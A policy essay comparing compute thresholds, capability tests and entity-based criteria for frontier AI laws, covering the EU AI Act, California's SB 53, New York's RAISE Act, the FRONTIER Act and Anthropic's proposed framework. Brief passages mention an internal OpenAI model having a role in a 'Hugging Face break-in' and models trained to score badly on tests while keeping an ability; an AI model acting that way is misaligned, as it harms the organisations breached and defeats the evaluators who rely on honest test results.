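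According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

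New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million to train and, unlike California's law, models distilled from them. Amendments in March 2026 substituted California's language, removing both the cost floor and the distillation clause. The change gave developers a uniform definition in two big states, and the loss of the cost floor widened the law slightly. But it also removed the only state provision aimed directly at distillation, where compute thresholds are weakest.

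Illinois used the same threshold in SB 315, and all three states have now enacted their laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The 10²⁶ figure goes back to one executive order, which set it as a stopgap, so the states' agreement is not independent support for it.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It used the states' threshold but would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and obtain a third-party audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

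In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every developer of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. Requirements for safety frameworks, yearly audits and outside verification would also depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill would displace.

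The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and set it so that the law covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. That would be hard to do without the power to lower it. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

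More depends on the number here than in the state laws. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the power applies only to "frontier models", so it would not reach a dangerous model below 10²⁶ either. States might not be able to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers in the same field. (The bill as introduced also has a drafting slip. It numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so the power to raise the threshold cites a subsection that doesn't exist.)

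The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, hoped to add language on containing models. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

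### One model, counted two ways

When one threshold is ten times higher than another, some models will exceed only the lower one. Even with a single threshold, the rules for counting compute can change whether a model exceeds it, especially when someone modifies the model after its release.

Suppose company A pretrains a language model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It spends another 1 × 10²⁵ generating private training data, most of which it discards, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. A year after release, someone trains the model further with 1 × 10²⁵.

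The EU count at release is 9.5 × 10²⁵, because it includes the compute used to generate the private data. SB 53 counts "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't mention compute used to generate data, so the California count could be either 8.5 × 10²⁵ or 9.5 × 10²⁵.

| Situation | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
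|---|---|---|
| A releases the model | 9.5 × 10²⁵, so A has systemic-risk duties | 8.5 or 9.5 × 10²⁵, so A is not covered |
| A trains it further | 10.5 × 10²⁵, and A's duties continue | 9.5 or 10.5 × 10²⁵, so the answer depends on the generated data |
| Company B trains it further and knows A's total | B adds 11 per cent and takes on no duties | Neither company is covered |
| Company B trains it further and cannot find or estimate A's total | B takes on systemic-risk duties | Neither company is covered |

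When A does the extra training, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider builds on it. California's statute leaves open whether the compute used to generate the training data counts toward the threshold. A cautious lawyer would count it, since A produced the data only to train the model, but a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

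The legal result changes if B does the same extra training, because California's definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. On the most natural reading, B's own 1 × 10²⁵ operations are far too few, even though the finished model may have taken more than 10²⁶ in total. This is a sensible protection for a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's huge model, but it also means that two companies can together produce a model above 10²⁶ without either having any duties under SB 53.

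Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For A's model that is about 3.2 × 10²⁵, so B falls well short. But if B does not know A's total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, and B used about three times that much. A modifier can acquire the full set of systemic-risk duties because the original developer did not disclose its training compute.

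The Commission made the rule relative because each additional training token costs more on a larger model, and it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. The 6ND formula shows how far this works. If a modifier trains the model on D′ more tokens, the one-third rule becomes

6ND′ > ⅓ × 6ND, or D′ > D/3

The parameter count cancels out, as the Commission intended, so the threshold depends on how much data the original model was trained on. A company would have to train Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on another 12 trillion tokens to become its provider, compared with 5.2 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, because Alibaba used more data. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold at present, and says the rule is mainly for the future.

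The rule allows the most additional training for the largest models. A company could add up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ before becoming the provider of the modified model. That is 17 times the amount that would bring a model trained from scratch under the systemic-risk rules. The original provider must still manage the risks of its own model, but the guidelines do not make it responsible for everything another company later trains the model to do.

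## The case for training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler published the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024, after governments had begun to adopt them. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, comes to much the same conclusion, and Transformer's October 2024 commentary, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, puts the case most plainly. All three argue that someone has to choose which models to test before any test results exist, and that training compute is the best basis available for that choice. None of them treats 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where danger starts.

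The main concern is abilities that no model has yet but a future one might, which Transformer calls "anticipated" risks. In 2024 the usual example was a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. If new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a regulator who tests only those models will find a dangerous ability when it first appears. That would leave some time to prepare defences before smaller models gain the same ability.

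### What compute has going for it

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler call this the most important property of compute and perhaps the most controversial. As evidence, Transformer pointed out that the models of the time (GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1) had roughly equal abilities and had used similar amounts of compute. A filter can work even if compute ranks two mid-sized models incorrectly, as long as the first model with a dangerous ability is above the threshold. If that model is below the threshold, the filter fails, even if compute and capability are highly correlated on average.

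A developer can also estimate compute before training starts. A large run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so the company has to work out the total for its own budget. This works only if most of the compute goes into a run that the company plans in advance, and if developers count it in roughly the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only two earlier sets of open guidelines for counting, one of them from an industry group. Heim and Koessler don't think the details matter much, because compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. A counting error of, say, 40 per cent changes the outcome only for models close to the threshold.

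A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with the same algorithms, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model. A benchmark cutoff is easier to evade, since a developer can train a model to do badly on one test and keep the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler count better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is a fair way to judge a developer's motives, but the regulator misses the model either way. So a compute threshold is hard to evade only if developers have no easy substitute for training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions one possible substitute, using less compute for training and more for inference. It also lists cruder methods of evasion, such as splitting up a training run, outsourcing part of it or moving it to a country with looser rules.

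Outsiders can check compute from the billing records of the few cloud companies that dominate the market. Some researchers also want chips that record their own use. But chip-hours show a company's total compute, while a regulator needs to know how much went into one model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, with the chip-hours, the type of work and the model involved. They want to verify a slowdown in AI research, which gives companies a strong reason to cheat. They think a basic version would fail under that pressure, but that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. A commentary in *Transformer* argues that cheating is less of a worry, because it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and then lying to the government about it when there is a good chance that someone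 would find out.

### Sparing small developers

Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold exempts developers who don't have much money. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million. These estimates are optimistic, since the same rental price of $1.80 an hour gives $125 million and $12.5 million at the chip speeds in the earlier Llama example. They named four models above 10²⁵ FLOP and thought there might be a few more. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the number of models above 10²³ FLOP at more than 200.

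Without such a threshold, every developer would have to test its models to show that they lack dangerous abilities. Transformer predicts that this would lead to thousands of pointless evaluations and put many start-ups out of business, because only large companies could afford the testing. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly argued in a 2026 exchange with the AI researcher Joshua Achiam that a compute threshold protects smaller models from regulation.

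How much protection a compute threshold gives depends on where it is set. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

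Sacks has a point about where the threshold is set. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, their $7 million run would now cost a little over $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. A fixed threshold therefore spares small developers only for a while, unless someone raises it or adds a second test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test to SB 53 alongside the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

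### Compute against its rivals

Heim and Koessler also ranked eleven possible measures, in what they call a first pass. These are seven of them:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No |
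| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

They gave compute only a medium mark for tracking risk. Five of the other six measures scored higher, at least for some risks, but a regulator can't use most of those until the model exists. Risk estimates are available early, but nobody yet knows how to make good ones for a technology this new. Compute's advantages are timing and convenience, so someone who doesn't need the answer before training has much less reason to prefer it.

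### Filter, then evaluate

The defenders want a two-stage system. The compute threshold selects models for testing, and the test results determine what the developer must do.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶. Before training, the company estimates the total and notifies the regulator. It also takes a few precautions immediately, mainly to secure the weights, because they could be stolen before testing is finished. Once the model is ready, the company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It should test the model after post-training and with the best prompts and tools it can find, since the raw pretrained model would look weaker than the one people will use.

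The developer then compares the results with capability thresholds. If the model exceeds one, the developer takes on duties that fit the danger, such as blocking certain uses. If it exceeds none, the developer may drop its precautions and stop the extra testing. Either way, the regulator can use what it learns about models of that size to reset the compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler thought that both Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act mostly fitted this design. They wanted the order to let companies relax their security once they had shown that a model was safe. They hoped the EU's detailed codes of practice would tie safeguards to test results rather than to compute alone. An early version of California's SB 1047 also had a way out, called the limited duty exemption, but legislators removed it. *thoughts on sb 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this made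 the bill more costly without improving safety.

The second stage is essential to the argument, because defenders of the filter don't claim that compute measures risk or that it should decide whether a developer may release a model. Transformer calls using compute to decide releases foolish, since many large models may turn out to be harmless. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement that uses compute as a limit. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for those above 10²², according to the institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the 10²⁴ limit. Supporting a filter doesn't require supporting such a limit, which would need a separate argument.

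Heim and Koessler do not want most AI rules to depend on compute. They would base anti-discrimination rules on how people use a model, and apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size. Specialised scientific models are a harder case. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when its users had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to include these tools would also cover a great many laboratories.

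### Answers to the usual objections

Defenders of compute thresholds answer the objection that better algorithms will make any fixed number obsolete by saying that regulators should change the number. Heim and Koessler wanted the American threshold reviewed at least every couple of months. They also suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. If the largest run used about 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, the figure already in the American state laws.

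It is less obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and tests that find models harmless are a reason to raise it. Transformer expects to raise it after each generation that proves safe, but explicitly leaves aside what to do once smaller models have dangerous abilities. That is a large omission, since the same ability may be more dangerous in a model that many more people can afford to train.

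Updating the threshold also requires a law that allows it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that Congress let an agency change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards. LawAI, the institute behind that article, warned in a commentary on California's AI legislation that legislators would probably leave out an updating mechanism unless someone championed it. SB 53 then let only the legislature change the compute threshold.

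A second criterion can cover models that a compute threshold misses. A 2026 article in JOLT Digest, the online publication of a Harvard law journal, gives distilled models as an example. The first version of SB 1047 could cover such models because it applied to models that either exceeded 10²⁶ operations or had similar capability. Legislators later changed the test to require both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought severely weakened the bill.

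An added criterion reduces misses if it is joined with "or" and false alarms if it is joined with "and". But an "or" clause about capability brings back some of the testing that the filter was supposed to avoid, because a small developer may have to test its model to find out whether the clause applies. The EU's arrangement seems better on this point because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, so the regulator has to act first.

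The defenders disagree about whether to count compute used after pretraining. Transformer would consider counting reinforcement learning and even inference. Heim and Koessler would count neither, because the scaling laws they rely on relate performance to pretraining compute, and because developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. They would instead set the threshold based on what finished products can do, then lower it about tenfold to allow for later improvements in post-training. For example, if finished models become worrying at 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, the threshold would be 10²⁵. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that existing enhancements are equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times, so another round of gains that large could use up the whole margin.

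### The facts the case depends on

The argument for a compute filter rests on six factual claims:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in models above the threshold.
2. Models with far less pretraining compute don't quickly catch up through post-training, distillation or inference. Heim and Koessler expected post-training to bring gradual gains, never enough to skip several generations of scaling.
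3. Developers can predict their totals, and outsiders can tell when a reported total is wrong.
4. Few models exceed the threshold, and the companies that train them can afford the tests.
5. Regulators change the number when the relationship between compute and capability changes.
6. The tests in the second stage find the dangerous abilities that a model has. If they don't, a regulator could select the right model and then lift its duties by mistake.

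## The case for tested capability instead of compute

If compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, the obvious alternative is to test the model and base the rules on the results. Critics of compute thresholds disagree about whether compute should keep a minor role, but they mostly agree on its flaws. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the model developer Cohere in 2024, gives the fullest account of them.

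### Hooker's argument

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, begins by pointing out that the link between compute and performance keeps changing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker credits cleaner data, post-training, distillation and better architectures. The trend is real, but her examples exaggerate the difference in compute because they compare parameter counts, and developers train small models on more data per parameter.

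A model's risk also depends on factors outside the main training run. Retrieval lets a model look up documents, and a long context window lets a user paste in whole books. Both add little or nothing to training compute, yet a user could supply sensitive biological data this way. Safety training can lower the risk, but a compute threshold applies equally to a model trained to refuse harmful requests and one that isn't. Extra inference compute can also make a model as capable as ones above the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that counting this compute would make the threshold depend on how people use the model.

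Anyone setting a threshold also has to predict how much compute it takes for a danger to appear, and Hooker thinks nobody can do this well. Scaling laws have a good record only for pretraining loss. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models.

Hooker concludes that a fixed compute threshold is the wrong tool. Fixed thresholds work for measures like birth weight, because the distribution hardly changes from year to year. When the relationship between compute and risk keeps shifting, a fixed number will soon be too high and miss dangerous models, or too low and catch harmless ones. One of her examples is the 10²³ threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without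 appearing much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

She proposes ranking each year's models on an index of several measures and examining the top 5 to 10 per cent. The index could include compute and benchmarks for the dangers a government worries about. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty is similarly relative, set at 60 per cent of median income. A percentile would give regulators a predictable amount of work, but a model's rank doesn't show how dangerous it is. If 200 models came out in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20 of them, whether 50 of the 200 could help make a weapon or none could.

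### The veto of SB 1047 and later criticism

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 two months after Hooker's essay appeared. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He worried about holding back innovation and wanted adaptable rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone.

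These objections support different alternatives. The worry about small models is a reason to test capability, while the complaint about basic functions is a reason to regulate uses. Rules about use can work for a hospital or a bank, but they do much less to stop someone planning an attack with stolen weights. Mass-casualty attacks were among the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Newsom was also a little unfair to SB 1047 when he presented a choice between counting computations and evaluating "the system's actual risks", because the bill did both. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, compute helped determine which models the bill covered, and developers then had to test those models for the risk of critical harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the bill's successor, SB 53, while the legislature was considering it, to require developers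 to state their capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded one, though compute still determined which developers had to do so.

In 2026 Joshua Achiam objected to standards based on FLOP in his exchange with Yo Shavit. That August the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. The agency would consult companies and update the definition regularly.

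The think tank's main worry is that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will soon cover too many models. It cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could also miss a distilled or compressed model with the same abilities as a covered one. A regularly updated definition could help with both problems, but the proposal leaves the agency to write it, which is the hard part. The think tank also wants the category to stay small and to include the models that pose unusual risks, but no definition could do both if 200 models could each help someone build a weapon.

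### How to build a capability threshold

A capability threshold needs to specify a harm, how much help from an AI model would make that harm much more likely, a measurable sign that a model can give that much help, a cutoff on that measure, and what happens when a model reaches it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers most of these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

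The harm is a mass-casualty biological attack by someone who lacks the expertise to carry it out alone. A model's help is worrying if it is substantially more useful to that person than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals.

Nobody can observe this directly without an attack, so the indicator comes from a human uplift study. Two groups of non-experts write plans for a fictitious attack, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Experts grade the plans from 0 to 100 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The difference between the groups' average scores is the model's uplift.

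Raman and colleagues set the cutoff at an uplift of 25 points. For studies that measure results against human experts, the cutoff is half the distance from non-expert to expert, provided this is at least 10 points. They chose levels well below full expert performance to leave a margin of safety, partly because tests can miss what a model can do and partly because developers can't recall open weights after release.

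A model above the cutoff poses an "intolerable risk", which could be grounds for stopping its development or release. A milder rule might let the developer continue once it had secured the weights and blocked dangerous biological requests.

Suppose the internet-only group averages 30 points, the group with the model averages 50, and experts average 66. The uplift is 20 points, which is below the 25-point cutoff. But the model closes more than half of the 36-point gap between the internet-only group and the experts, so it exceeds a cutoff set at half that gap.

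Small studies also measure uplift imprecisely. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in their scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 7 to 33 points. Raman and colleagues say a developer might compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the cutoff. If the interval includes the cutoff, they recommend a larger study. In this example, the study would need more than 120 people in each group to bring the upper end below 25.

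### Where judgement enters

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model with the previous one instead of with the internet, and each adds 10 points, no model comes near the 25-point cutoff, but the third gives 30 points more help than the internet alone. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and particularly oppose using previous models as the baseline for models with open weights. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most companies' safety frameworks nevertheless use existing AI models or tools as the baseline.

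Whoever sets a capability threshold also has to decide which attackers to worry about. Amazon's cyber threshold assumes a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's thresholds cover both beginners and experts. A model that teaches standard methods may help a beginner a great deal but an expert hardly at all. A model that finds unknown software flaws may be most useful to an expert, so a study of beginners could miss the danger.

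Many of the companies' thresholds also depend on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" or "significant". Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Jackson and colleagues want to replace these words with numbers, and simple yes-or-no answers with probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different steps and conditions in an attack and update them as evidence comes in. For phishing, the network might include the quality of the fake messages and how well the attacker can target them. Such a network could show that a model is approaching a threshold before it crosses it, but people would still have to choose how much risk is too much.

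Even a precise cutoff has to be chosen. Raman and colleagues treat a 25-point uplift as intolerable, which was roughly Anthropic's "yellow line" at the time. Anthropic reserved its "red line" for models that brought non-experts up to expert level. LawAI, defending legal thresholds in general, has pointed out that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, and the same is true of 25 points and 10²⁶ FLOP. But a biologist can examine the plans and explain what the extra 25 points would let someone do, while nobody can explain this for a tenfold increase in compute.

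### Choosing which models to test

No regulator could require a study with 240 participants for every new model. Transformer argued in reply to Newsom that there must first be some way to choose which models to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already pointed out that if a law covers only models with dangerous capabilities, someone has to judge whether a model is likely to have them before knowing whether the law applies. Heim and Koessler call the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", because they think capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds.

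One answer is to test models in two stages. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with open benchmarks, which are quick and cheap, and sending only the models that score high to experts for intensive testing. One such benchmark is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

For example, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and five are dangerous. If a benchmark flags four of those five and 5 per cent of the harmless models, 54 models would need full testing. That number is manageable, but the benchmark would miss one dangerous model. Lowering the cutoff might catch it, but would mean more full tests.

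This is a good reply to Transformer's claim that abandoning compute thresholds would require expensive evaluations of every model. It is less convincing when a developer has a reason to make its model score badly, and it doesn't help before training, when there is no model to test.

Regulators could also compare new models with ones that testers have found to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues describe a rule that would apply only to models expected to exceed the most capable broad model shown to lack dangerous capabilities. If testers cleared a more capable model, every model expected to perform worse than it would also be exempt. The threshold would therefore rise quickly, and the rule would cover fewer models as regulators learned more.

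It is hard to know which model will perform worse. A planned model might use less compute and data than the safe one but have a better algorithm, and the details needed to judge this are often trade secrets. A model could also be weaker overall but stronger in biology, particularly if its developer trained it on biological data. A regulator could check this after training with benchmarks in the relevant fields, but before training it would have to rely on the developer's forecasts or on inputs such as compute. As a compromise, Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a compute threshold that falls by a set formula as new models' benchmark results show how much more developers can get from the same compute.

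## The case for covering large developers and using several criteria

Compute thresholds and capability tests both select individual models for regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes selecting companies instead. Under entity-based regulation, a developer that spends enough on AI takes on safety duties for its work as a whole, however much compute any one model used. A related proposal keeps the compute threshold but combines it with other criteria, such as the developer's revenue or evaluation results.

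### Dangers outside any one model

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from a model's properties, and a rule about how developers handle models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would not address them. A company might guard a powerful training algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent sabotage.

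Other dangers come from several models working together. A developer could run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any threshold, on a task that would otherwise need a large one. It could also pair a highly capable agent with a weaker model trained on secret pathogen data. These are thought experiments, but the Hugging Face break-in was a real case of danger arising inside a company. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered the internal OpenAI model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

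Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law often regulates banks and insurers as institutions, with duties that depend on their size, because their products change quickly and an internal failure can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs individually because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits a model that the developer hosts and keeps updating, but a model with published weights is more like a drug.

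A law that covers the company also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and recombine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. It might also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

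Proponents' best argument for covering developers based on their spending is that these developers can't escape the law by not looking for dangerous capabilities. If a law applies only to developers whose models have those capabilities, they have a reason not to look. This matters because governments still depend on large developers for much of what they know about these models.

### Measuring a company

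Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A spending test continues to exempt any company with a small budget, whereas a fixed compute threshold exempts fewer small developers as computation gets cheaper.

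SB 53 uses revenue instead, which is easy to audit, but a well-funded company could train a dangerous model before it sold anything. Research spending would identify such a company earlier, but it is harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause counts spending on models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning across many areas, and a company could argue for years about which of its projects have that aim. *The FRONTIER Act* is more concrete because it counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company records it as an expense or an investment.

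A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. User numbers give some idea of how many people a failure could affect. But a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, so this threshold alone could miss a laboratory that has not yet released anything.

A company might also try to avoid a size test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating businesses under common control as one, and Ball's draft does the same with users. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

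### Combining criteria

SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers above both 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test reduces the burden on small developers but doesn't extend the requirement to high-revenue developers whose models all stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", a category that California defines by compute alone.

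California's choice of which companies to cover also matters in New York and Illinois, because their laws closely follow California's. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists this choice among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The EU combines compute with other evidence that can change a model's classification in either direction. A provider can contest the classification of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. But the systemic-risk rules do not exempt small companies.

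Evaluation results can also determine what happens to a developer after other criteria have brought it under the law. Anthropic (2026) proposed this in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover companies that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models that require more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

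These companies would test their models for catastrophic risks and hire an independent evaluator to review the results. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or restrictions on the models. The company would also publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. This gives the proposal some features of entity-based regulation.

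The compute condition excludes few companies that meet the spending condition. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost at most about $12.5 million by the 2024 estimates given earlier, and $1 billion is 80 times that. The compute condition does exclude a company that earns a lot from AI software but trains no large models. Choosing 10²⁵ instead of California's 10²⁶ also affects which of a large developer's models count, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models fell below California's threshold.

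### Sacks's objection

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he had already argued for using product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation, Sacks added that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and might gain an advantage as a result.

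EconoTimes' account of those remarks mentions only the compute threshold, not the size of the developer. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June framework's proposals (quoted in TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates those ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

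If the bill keeps the framework's size test, most of Sacks's objection no longer applies. Suppose a startup trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spends $100 million on research that year and earns $40 million. It exceeds the compute threshold but is far below both dollar amounts in the size test, so the rules would not apply to it. Sacks's point about the cost of compliance is a good argument for having a size test.

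Sacks may still be partly right about "eventually". A successful startup can pass $500 million in AI revenue, even though the framework adjusts that figure for inflation. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, but the framework doesn't direct the agency to raise the figure as the industry grows. The framework also has no rule for how to treat a company that builds on someone else's model. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks gave Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor as examples, saying they had taken the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. If the original developer's compute counted towards the 10²⁵ threshold, such a company could come under the rules once its AI revenue passed $500 million, even if it did little training itself.

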